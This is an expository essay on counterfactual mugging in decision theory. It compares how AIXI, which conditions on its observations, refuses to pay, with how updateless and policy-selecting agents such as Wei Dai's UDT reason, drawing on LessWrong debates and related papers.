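# Counterfactual mugging and universal agents that condition on their observations

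## The problem and the agent

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. A reliable predictor tosses a coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent gains nothing by paying. But anyone choosing a plan before the toss would choose to pay on tails, because a 50% chance of winning $10,000 is worth far more than a 50% chance of losing $100.

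The problem bears on the standard assumption that a rational agent revises its beliefs when it observes something and then acts on the revised beliefs. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, always does this. It starts with every computable description of the world it might be in and drops those that its observations contradict. The usual view is that AIXI refuses to pay, though some doubt that anyone can pose the problem to AIXI at all.

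### Nesov's statement

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, set out the version that later writers discuss. Omega, the predictor, comes to you and reports that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it has therefore decided to ask you for $100. Nothing else in the world will go differently whether you pay or not. Omega then describes the other branch, meaning the way things would have gone on heads: it would have given you $10,000 if you would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. It would not have needed to ask, because Omega can work out what you would do in a situation that never arises. (A commenter under the post pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran on Korff, who had come to the same problem independently.)

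Nesov added several stipulations, each of which rules out an easy way to avoid the problem. For example, you know that Omega is absolutely honest, so you cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the coin was loaded or that the $10,000 never existed.

You also learn of the deal only after the toss. Nesov points out that if you had known earlier, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you didn't pay Omega. On tails, you would then lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, and there would be no puzzle. According to LessWrong's reference page on the problem, people generally agree that an agent who can commit in advance should do so. The dispute is about what an agent should do if it had no chance to commit.

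The deal happens only once, and you will never meet Omega again. Otherwise, paying could be an ordinary investment: $100 now for a better chance at $10,000 next time. One commenter on Nesov's post compared the deal to an everyday case. A sweepstakes company comes to your house with the last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, picks the loser, and later asks for his $100 back. Most people feel that they owe Bob the money. But unlike Omega, Bob is a friend whose goodwill has future value. Omega's offer also depends on whether you would pay after losing, while, as another commenter noted, nothing in the story makes Bob's handing over a winning ticket depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing one.

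Nesov's postscript stipulates that the coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a truly random toss produces some worlds with heads and others with tails, so you might pay $100 for the sake of a real counterpart who collects $10,000 in another world. Nesov rules this out by supposing that the coin lands tails in the overwhelming majority of worlds. "Fair" can then only describe what you knew before the toss, and the branch where you receive $10,000 does not exist for practical purposes.

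The payoffs are simple enough to set out in full.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, the expected value of paying if asked is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Nesov ended by asking whether giving up the $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of "winning".

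Both calculations use the same goal and the same sums of money, but they give heads a different weight, *h*. Paying is worth 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*), which is positive whenever *h* exceeds 100/10,100, or just under one per cent. Before the toss, *h* is one half. For someone who has updated on an honest Omega's report of tails, *h* is zero. The disagreement is therefore only about whether observing tails should change *h*.

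### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described AIXI as an agent that interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a perception, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and it is AIXI's only source of information about the world.

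Hutter models the environment as a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards, one cycle at a time. Each program is a hypothesis about the world. The agent and the environment each have a workspace that the other cannot read, so the environment receives only the agent's actions.

Counterfactual mugging fits this scheme in outline. In one cycle AIXI receives an observation that amounts to "the coin landed tails; please pay $100". It then pays or refuses, and receives a reward. Hutter assumes that rewards are bounded and never negative, so we add 100 to every payoff to avoid a reward of -100. On tails, paying then gives 0 and refusing gives 100. An agent that would pay on tails receives 10,100 on heads. Before the toss, the expected reward is 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing, so paying is still better by 4,950. After tails, refusing is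 still better by 100.

AIXI does not know which program generates its perceptions, so it starts by considering all of them. Its starting weights, called the universal prior, give a program of ℓ bits weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff devised this kind of prior for predicting sequences, and Hutter extended it to programs that respond to actions. The agent follows Epicurus in keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and Ockham in giving simpler explanations more weight.

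AIXI learns by conditioning, which means eliminating programs that contradict its history and rescaling the weights of the rest. After some number of cycles, it feeds each program the actions it has taken and eliminates the program unless it outputs exactly the observations and rewards that occurred. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, which are divided by their total so that they sum to one again. Suppose there were only three programs, with lengths of 3, 4 and 5 bits and hence weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. If the next observation contradicts the shortest program, the weights of the other two become 2/3 and 1/3. No later calculation includes anything the eliminated program would have output.

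Chance needs no separate treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic programs, as Hutter (2012) notes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI represents a fair coin as two groups of programs with equal total weight, one that outputs heads and one that outputs tails. Once it observes how the coin landed, it rules out the group that output the other result.

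What remains is the choice of an action. The same article puts the whole agent into one line, which is easier to follow in two pieces:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m})$$

The *W* at the end stands for a sum over programs:

$$W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

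- *k* is the current cycle and *m* the last cycle of the agent's life;
- *a*, *e* and *r*, with a subscript for the cycle, are the action, the perception (observation and reward together) and the reward alone;
- the subscript 1:*m* marks a whole sequence, from the first cycle to the last;
- *q* is an environment program and ℓ(*q*) its length in bits;
- *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1:m</sub>) is what program *q* outputs when it receives those actions;
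- "arg max" picks out the action for which the expression after it is largest.

*W* adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a particular sequence of perceptions in response to a particular sequence of actions. The part of that sequence before cycle *k* is the actual history, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts the history, and conditioning needs no separate step. (The formula omits the division by the total weight because dividing every option by the same number doesn't change which one is best.) The bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. AIXI averages over what it might perceive next and assumes that it will choose the best action after each possible perception, until the end of its life.

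No computer can run this procedure exactly, because the sum over all programs is uncomputable, so AIXI serves as a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind with Hutter among its co-authors, still treats AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though it does not earn the most in every environment. The report also points out that AIXI, being uncomputable, lies outside its own class of hypotheses. None of the programs it considers is a model of AIXI itself, which is awkward in a problem in which a being predicts what the agent will do.

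### Policies, and environments that respond to them

A policy maps every possible history to an action, so it specifies what the agent would do even in situations it never meets. The post *SUDT*, which presents a toy decision theory, illustrates this definition using counterfactual mugging with the sides of the coin swapped. The agent has a decision to make only when Omega asks for money, and it can either pay or refuse, so there are exactly two deterministic policies.

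Every agent, including AIXI, has a policy in this sense, but agents differ in how they arrive at it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, contrast two procedures. An agent can take its observation as given and compute the best action. Or it can consider all the mappings from observations to actions, select the best one, and only then look up the action it prescribes for the observation the agent has made. They call the second procedure policy selection. The two usually give the same answer, because reacting to what one has seen is usually part of the best policy.

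Updateful and updateless agents act differently in counterfactual mugging. An *updateful* agent evaluates actions only by the beliefs it holds after conditioning on its observations. When it hears "tails", it drops the heads branch, compares −100 with 0, and refuses to pay. An *updateless* agent compares the two policies by its prior, which gives an expected value of 4,950 for paying when asked and 0 for refusing. It therefore pays, although it knows that the coin landed tails. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes updateless decision theory as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do. An updateless agent still uses its observations to determine which action its policy prescribes, but not to re-evaluate the policy. AIXI is updateful because its formula scores actions only by programs that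 fit the history.

The same survey discusses a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, but without an all-knowing stranger. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to an opponent who is trying to guess which it is. She prefers that the opponent not learn when the card is high. Showing a low card does her no harm in that hand, but if she shows her low cards, her reluctance to show a card reveals that it is high. To keep her high cards secret, she must also hide her low cards, even though hiding a low card doesn't help her in that hand.

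Unlike most environments, Alice's opponent and Omega respond to what the agent would have done as well as to what it does. An environment is *policy-dependent* if its outputs can depend on what the agent would do in histories that do not occur. Related definitions have appeared in work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual model, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action, and makes both also depend on the agent's policy. One of its examples is a self-driving car that is known to be cautious, so other drivers cut in front of it whatever it does on a given day.

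Bell and colleagues use Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this family, as their formal example. A predictor has put money in an opaque box if it expects you to take only that box. You may take the opaque box alone or together with a transparent one that certainly contains money. In their version, the agent's policy takes one box with probability *x*. Taking one box pays 10 with probability *x* and otherwise 0, while taking both pays 15 with probability *x* and otherwise 5. For any fixed *x*, taking both boxes is better by 5. But the policy's expected reward is 5 + 5*x*, so the best policy always takes one box.

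Counterfactual mugging has the same form. Let *x* now be the probability that the policy pays when asked. The expected reward is −100*x* on tails and 10,000*x* on heads, although the agent is asked to pay only on tails. Before the toss, the policy's expected reward is 4,950*x*, which is greatest at *x* = 1. The reward on heads thus depends on the policy for tails, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor responds to the policy for the choice you are facing, so the person who takes one box is the one who finds it full. LessWrong's reference page calls counterfactual mugging a "mixed-upside" case, meaning that the benefit of being updateless can go to a version of you other than the one who pays.

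The "extended environments" in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) come closest to Omega's abilities, since they can simulate the agent and base their outputs on its hypothetical behaviour. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between environments that respond to an agent's policy and those that respond only to its realised actions. Hutter's programs receive only realised actions. If the coin lands heads, AIXI's actions contain no record of what it would have done on tails, so a program would have to get that information some other way to reward the right agents.

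### From the story to a history

Readers know that Omega is honest, predicts correctly and would have paid on heads because Nesov states this in the post. The comments showed how much the case for paying depends on these assurances. One reader introduced No-mega, an equally trustworthy being who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Then a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about one third. Other commenters replied that Omega's existence is part of the problem and No-mega's is not. That is a correct reading of Nesov, but it relies on someone being able to say what is part of the problem.

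AIXI receives Omega's assurance as just another observation, a string of symbols that many programs could have produced. In some of these programs, a being like Omega really would have paid if the coin had landed heads. In others, a swindler says the same words, heads was never possible, or the program simply prints the sentence and there is no other branch. What would an agent that knows the world only through its history have to observe to be in Nesov's problem, rather than merely facing someone who asks for $100?

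## Why a conditioning agent refuses, and the case that it should

Suppose AIXI has somehow learned that it is in Nesov's problem. The usual one-line account on LessWrong is that AIXI would not give Omega the money, because it updates. This doesn't explain how updating leads to the refusal, or whether refusing is a mistake.

### Two environments

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, a LessWrong post on ways to design a selfish agent, Wei Dai listed AIXI among the agents that refuse to pay. A reader asked why, since it was unclear how AIXI would reason about such a problem at all. A reply replaced AIXI's universal prior with one containing only two environments, one in which Omega's coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails, each with a weight of 0.5, and left the rest of AIXI unchanged.

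Adding $100 to each dollar amount, as before, and dividing by 10,100 puts the amounts between 0 and 1. Then −$100 becomes 0, $0 becomes about 0.0099 and $10,000 becomes 1.

| | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.0099 |
| After tails | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.0099 + 1 × 0.0099 = 0.0099 |

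Between the two rows, the observation "tails" eliminates the heads environment, and the tails environment ends up with all the weight.

Refusing has the same value in both rows because it earns 0.0099 however the coin lands. The value of paying drops from 0.5 to 0 because all of its reward was in the heads environment. A bigger prize on heads, even a billion dollars, would not change this, because AIXI would multiply it by zero too.

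The first row assumes that the heads environment can somehow tell what the agent would have done on tails. The second row needs no such assumption. Once the heads environment has zero weight, it doesn't matter what it would have paid or to whom, so the refusal holds on any account of how Omega makes its predictions. (The reader who had asked the question remained unsure that a model with two environments represents AIXI fairly.)

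Another commenter thought the answer depends on what AIXI maximises. An AIXI that maximises money in its own timeline refuses, whereas one that maximises money across all its copies in a multiverse pays, because some of those copies see heads and collect. The reply replaced the coin toss with the parity of the quadrillionth digit of pi. This is a *logical coin*, meaning that a mathematical fact the agent has not worked out determines the outcome. The digit is the same in every universe, so if it comes up tails, no copy collects $10,000. Yet an agent that did not know the digit would still gain, in expectation, by committing to pay. Omega could use a different digit in each universe so that some copies win. But it tells AIXI which digit it used, so AIXI's observations rule out every universe with a different one, just as they ruled out the heads environment.

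### Why recomputing is not the cause

AIXI recomputes its action in every cycle, but that alone does not explain why it refuses. An agent can recompute every time and still reach the answer it would have committed to. A commenter under Dai's post made this point in response to another's suggestion that AIXI refuses because an agent that always reconsiders can never commit to anything.

An updateless agent is an example. It pays without a contract to hold it to its plan, because each time it repeats the comparison in the first row of the table, it finds 0.5 against 0.0099. Contracts work by preventing or penalizing some actions, which the commenter called a workaround. An agent with a better decision theory would not take those actions anyway.

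Suppose that before the first cycle, AIXI works out what it will do after every possible sequence of perceptions, and from then on only looks up its actions. In Hutter's formula, a maximum follows each sum over perceptions, so the plan contains the best action for each perception taken separately. After "tails", AIXI compares paying with refusing using only the programs that output tails, so the entry for tails is "refuse". The whole plan has an expected reward of 0.0099. The same plan with "pay" in that entry would have had an expected reward of 0.5, given a heads environment that could read it, so AIXI has given up the difference before observing anything.

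An AIXI that never recomputed would thus behave the same as one that always does. AIXI refuses to pay because, when it scores the action that follows tails, it counts only environments where the coin lands tails, whether it does the scoring before the toss or after.

### An agent that would bind itself

AIXI can still win the $10,000 if it learns of the deal early enough. Suppose that, one cycle before the toss, someone offers it the contract from Nesov's post, under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. If AIXI signs and the coin lands tails, it pays, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. *Embedded Agency* describes a framework in which each reward depends on the history so far and the latest action. A signature is part of the history, so the reward on heads can depend on whether AIXI signed, rather than on what an unsigned AIXI would have done on tails. Signing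 is worth $4,950 in expectation and not signing is worth nothing, so AIXI signs, and would pay up to $4,950 for the opportunity.

The standard complaint against agents that refuse is that, by their own calculations, they would rather be agents that pay. Dai calls them not reflectively consistent. An AI of this kind that applied its decision theory to itself would find the theory inadequate and modify itself.

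Two of the three designs for a selfish agent in Dai's post have this defect and refuse to pay Omega. One is an agent like AIXI, which values only what it perceives. The other starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. The third design avoids the problem because the agent's fixed goals include a detailed description of itself, but people are not born with such a description in their brains. Dai thought it plausible that humans are, or once were, agents of the first two kinds.

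A reader of the post doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer, and asked whether there was any other objection to the AIXI-like design. The reply was a case in which you are about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, you have an even chance of becoming either copy, so the first option is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 to you and the second is worth ½ × 2 = 1. You therefore want the chooser to pick the second. But if the chooser is as selfish as you are, it will pick the first, because that gives it one unit instead of none.

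Here the beneficiary certainly exists, so the selfish copy can defend its choice only by saying that the other copy is someone else, not that the other branch is unreal. AIXI's choice doesn't depend on which defence is available, because it counts only the rewards it expects to receive itself.

### Paying improves nothing

The simplest argument for refusing starts from Nesov's stipulation that paying changes nothing else in the world. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only moves $100 from you to Omega. Someone who refuses can grant that refusing would have cost them $10,000 had the coin landed heads. They deny that this matters now, so repeating it does not answer them.

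Those who would pay reply that the refuser, given the chance before the toss, would have spent thousands of dollars to prevent this refusal. The refuser can agree with that too. Before the toss, the contract offered an even chance of $10,000. After tails that chance is gone, so paying would be like buying a lottery ticket already known to have lost.

Payers may then argue that agents who pay come out $4,950 ahead on average across both branches. Refusers object that this is circular, because the average gives half its weight to heads, and whether heads should still have any weight is the point in dispute. But evaluating the options on tails alone is just as circular, since it assumes that only tails counts.

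A defender of paying can argue that anyone who studies the problem before meeting Omega is still in the position of someone before the toss, and that the purpose of studying it is to settle how to act later. From that position, both outcomes are possible and paying is the better plan. This argument works as advice to readers, but it does not apply to someone who meets Omega without having thought about the problem, which is the case Nesov's problem describes.

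The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a symmetric variant, makes a stronger case against refusing. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, people who always pay gain $9,900 and people who always refuse gain nothing. The refusers therefore cannot claim that refusing at least leaves them better off in the actual world.

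An updateful agent refuses in this variant if it treats what it does on tails as independent of what it would have done on heads, because paying then looks like a pure loss of $100. If it instead takes its payment on tails as a sign that it would also have paid on heads, paying predicts the $10,000, so it pays while remaining certain of tails. In Nesov's original, the same reasoning gains the agent nothing, because the prize is available only on heads. The variant therefore counts against agents that update and treat the branches as independent, but an agent can refuse in the original problem without being one of them.

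Doubt about the argument can be a reason to pay. Suppose you assign probability *p* to the view from before the toss being right. Paying then has an expected gain of 4,950*p* and an expected loss of 100(1 − *p*), so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 100/5,050, or just under 2%. The comparison works only if a dollar under one theory can be weighed against a dollar under another, and it does not settle which theory is true. AIXI cannot use this reasoning because it has no uncertainty about its own formula.

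### The evidence for tails is conclusive

Omega never lies and has reported tails, so the agent knows that the coin landed tails. People who favor paying accept this, and dispute only whether the agent should therefore ignore the heads case when deciding.

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that a conditioning agent is right to refuse. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the action whose consequences you expect to be best, given that you take it. His essay is mostly about *anthropics*, the question of what you can infer about the world from your own place in it, but his argument also covers Omega's coin. He finds maximising expected value with updated beliefs appealing in its own right, without support from arguments about betting. In his view, the branch in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", even though it had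 equal weight beforehand.

In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai finds it odd to combine this view with a willingness to bind oneself. If you care only about the real world, and are sure that there is only one, your later self is strictly better placed to choose than your earlier self, because it has learned more about which world is real. He asks why a sound decision theory would have the earlier self overrule the later one.

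DiGiovanni replied that the later self also has different incentives. His example was Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he foresees that you will pay him at the cash machine. In the desert, you need to be someone who will pay, but once you reach the machine, you are better off keeping your money.

The reply explains why the two selves disagree, but the explanation has a problem. Both selves want money for themselves, yet learning a fact is enough to make their goals conflict. This is close to Dai's agent whose circle of concern shrinks with each observation. On this reading, when AIXI observes tails, it learns which branch it is in and also stops working for the AIXI that would have seen heads. The evidence about the coin justifies the first change, but it is less clear that it justifies the second.

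### Wishing to have been a payer

In Newcomb's problem, anyone who wishes to be the sort of person who takes one box can do so by taking one box. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, you may wish you were a payer who had seen heads, but paying now will not make you one. If you refuse, you learn that you were never committed to paying, and you still have your $100. People who take one box often say that a rational agent should do what wins, even if it has to abandon its way of reasoning, and by that standard an agent that has seen tails should keep the money.

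The case for refusing is easier to feel when the stakes are higher. Suppose you are asked to give up your hand on tails, and the reward on heads is your life. Before the toss, this might be a good bargain. But once the coin has landed tails and your life is in no danger, you would want a very good reason to give up your hand. Those who favour paying compare the bargain to mutual aid, in which someone risks great harm to save you because they trust you to do the same for them. The comparison explains why paying can feel honourable, but in mutual aid the other person exists and needs the help.

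DiGiovanni's answer depends on whether the agent had an opportunity to commit. He likens his view to the claim that an agent able to commit to a policy for counterfactual mugging should pay, while an agent "born into" the problem should not. His essay tests this view mainly on a pair of bets from Briggs (2010) in which an updating agent seems to lose money needlessly.

Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the two awakenings apart. With round figures filled in, the bets are these:

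- On Sunday, before she sleeps, she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails.
- At each awakening, she can take a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to Beauty. When she wakes, she considers tails twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many awakenings like this one. (Not everyone who updates on such evidence would agree, but DiGiovanni grants it for the sake of the objection.) She knows she will decide the same way on both days, so on tails she counts the $6 twice. The second bet then seems to be worth ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67, and she takes it. She ends up losing $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + $12), which is worse than anything that happens to a refuser in Nesov's problem.

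DiGiovanni's answer depends on whether Beauty could commit herself on Sunday. If she could, then given her beliefs that day she should accept only the first bet, which would avoid the sure loss. If she could not, then on waking she faces a single bet that is favourable given her beliefs. The two bets together lose money, but that does not show that accepting this one is a mistake. An agent that refuses to pay Omega can make the same argument.

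One objection is that an agent who would always commit not to act on its updated beliefs doesn't really accept those beliefs. DiGiovanni replies that EDT compares only the actions open to the agent. A commitment removes some of those actions, so the agent can consistently follow its updated beliefs when it is free and keep the commitment when it is bound. He cites Hedden (2015) as a precedent in academic philosophy. Hedden defends "time-slice rationality", the view that what it is rational for an agent to do now depends on its present state of mind, and that plans it made or would have made at other times have no authority of their own.

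Some people hold, as a basic principle, that a decision should be the best one from the standpoint of a prior. DiGiovanni sees no reason to decide from a standpoint he no longer occupies, but concedes that he can't call these people wrong. The disagreement may be partly about what decision theory is for. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of academics' lack of interest in LessWrong's decision theories to a semantic disagreement about the project. A commitment you would have liked to make earlier is relevant if the project is to design agents or to work out what to commit to, but not if it is to choose an action at the moment of choice.

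DiGiovanni recommends binding yourself from now on by becoming updateless with respect to the beliefs you hold when you make the change, subject to the other caveats in his essay. An agent that follows this advice will pay in any counterfactual mugging whose coin result it did not know when it made the change, and refuse in any whose result it already knew.

In the comments on DiGiovanni's essay, Dai found this cut-off suspicious. Agents that expect such problems have reason to make themselves updateless, especially if they can't foresee the details and want to leave those to a later self with more computing power. Most decisions ever made might then come from agents whose predecessors had made themselves updateless. Dai thought it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, whereas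 nobody has bound him.

Dai then imagined someone who is not yet persuaded of updatelessness but resolves today that, if they ever are, they will adopt it with today's beliefs as their prior. Once persuaded, they might reflect that at fifteen they would have made the same resolution with the beliefs they had then, if they had known of the idea. Only a historical accident kept them from doing so, and they might ask what stops them from acting as though they had. DiGiovanni sees no accident to correct. He accepts that updating would have been a mistake from the perspective of a hypothetical predecessor choosing a plan, but he does not share that perspective.

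This defence fits AIXI less well than it fits a person. Someone who meets Omega without warning never considered the deal before the toss, but AIXI did, in a sense. Before its first observation, its prior gave some weight to every computable environment, including any computable version of Omega's offer. But AIXI had no way to act on that weight. Its formula fixes how it will choose in every later cycle, and none of its actions can change that unless some environment offers it a contract. AIXI is therefore right to refuse if it is judged by which actions were available. But DiGiovanni also sets aside the view from before the toss because he never occupied it, and that reason does not apply to AIXI.

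## The updateless position: choose a policy before conditioning

An updateless agent pays Omega after seeing tails because it still judges its options by its prior. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) describes how such an agent decides.

### Dai's proposal

Dai introduced UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post that puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. The algorithm has access to its own source code and receives an input X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data. It chooses an output Y by comparing what would follow if it returned each possible output.

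Any program that runs S on X will receive Y. If another program contains a differently written procedure that always returns the same output as S, the choice of Y also determines what that procedure returns on X. Dai calls this a logical consequence of the choice. It connects the two branches of counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands heads, nobody asks the agent for money and S never receives the input "tails", but Omega works out what S would return on that input and bases the payment on it.

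Dai treats the physical world as a program that contains the agent's own program, S. The agent does not know which program the world is, so it has a list of programs, a weight for each, and a utility function that scores the ways they might run. A "mathematical intuition" module estimates how the programs would run if S returned each possible output, and S picks the output with the highest expected utility. The weights stay the same when the input X arrives. S can ignore a program that never runs S on X and does not otherwise depend on S's output, only because such a program adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option.

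Dai writes out counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, with the sides of the coin swapped. With Nesov's labels, the program works like this:

1. The agent starts with a balance of $100.
2. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay".
3. If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction procedure on S and the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay".

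Each side of the coin has a weight of one half. If S returns "pay" and Omega predicts it correctly, the final balance is $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", the balance is $100 either way. S makes this comparison after receiving the input "tails", whereas AIXI would at that point compare $0 with $100.

Omega's predictions do not have to be perfect. Suppose Omega predicts "pay" with probability *a* if S would pay and with probability *b* if S would refuse. On average, returning "pay" then gains 5,000(*a* − *b*) and costs 50, so it is better whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point.

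An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and S is scored on how accurately it states the probability that each ball drawn will be red. The best policy is to state 5/10 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. An agent that updated would give the same answers. What S predicts after a red ball doesn't affect its score in cases where the first ball was white, so the best policy fits each prediction to the cases in which S will make it. Omega's offer is different because what the agent does on tails affects its payment on heads.

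One can read Dai's weights as part of the agent's preferences, representing how much it cares about each program. Dai even suggests that an agent should by default have preferences over all mathematical structures, since we cannot rule out that they all exist or that we care about them directly. When such an agent sees tails, it learns which branch it is in but still cares about the other one, so DiGiovanni's point that the heads branch does not exist would not persuade it. However, this makes paying easier to justify than in Nesov's problem, where the agent wants money in the one real world and the puzzle is why it should pay for the sake of any other.

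### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai's original version, now called UDT1, chooses an output only for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for the expected utility of returning Y on input X:

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

Here *E* is one way all the programs on the list might run, and *U*(*E*) is its utility. *M* is the mathematical intuition module, and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned *Y* on *X*.

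Choosing one output at a time can lead an agent to a worse result. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenters also simulate what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent expects, based on its prior, that its counterpart takes $10. Taking $10 then earns $10, while taking $20 earns nothing. The counterpart can reason in the same way, so both take $10 instead of $20.

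Dai's later version, UDT1.1, scores complete mappings *f* from inputs to outputs:

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

The agent finds the mapping with the highest score and returns the output that mapping assigns to the actual input. Of the four mappings in the coin example, taking $10 on both results earns $10, taking $20 on both earns $20, and the two mixed mappings earn nothing, so the agent takes $20. As McAllister points out, the calculation does not depend on any input, so the agent could do it once and remember the answer. Both versions pay in counterfactual mugging, where the revision makes no difference because the agent has a choice only when the input is "tails".

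### What a policy selector can do

Soares and Fallenstein's general argument for selecting policies is that an agent that does so can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, while the reverse is not always possible.

A conditioning agent's responses to all possible observations form a policy, which the policy selector considers along with all the others. If that policy is the best available, the selector adopts it and behaves exactly like the conditioning agent. Otherwise, it chooses one with a higher expected value. In counterfactual mugging, the better policy is to pay on tails, which a conditioning agent never does.

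The argument compares the two agents by their expected value under the prior, but someone who has seen tails need not accept that measure. The argument has more force for someone building an agent without knowing what it will face, which is how Soares and Fallenstein present the choice.

### Counterfactual blackmail

The main example involves an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty obtains its source code and can use it to predict the AI perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

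Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory among academics, judges an action by what it causes. Once the virus has been released, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A policy selector refuses to pay, because an agent with that policy never receives the threat and loses nothing, while an agent that pays loses $100 million.

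This is an easier case for policy selection than counterfactual mugging. If the researcher predicts perfectly, an agent whose policy is to refuse never sees the virus, so it never suffers the consequences of refusing. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose policy is to pay Omega loses $100 half the time.

The two problems would be more alike if the researcher made mistakes. Suppose the researcher always releases the virus against a payer, and releases it against a refuser with probability *e*. Refusing then costs 150*e* million dollars on average and paying costs 100 million, so refusing is the better policy when *e* is below two thirds. But a refuser who does see the virus loses $50 million more than it would by paying. Like an agent that pays Omega on tails, it can justify the loss only by what its policy achieves in a branch it is not in.

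The result also depends on the researcher adapting to the AI. If the researcher would release the virus whatever the AI's policy, refusing would only make the outcome worse. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge a related problem in a game devised by Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human, who has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so its ability to predict the human's choice leaves it with less money than the human.

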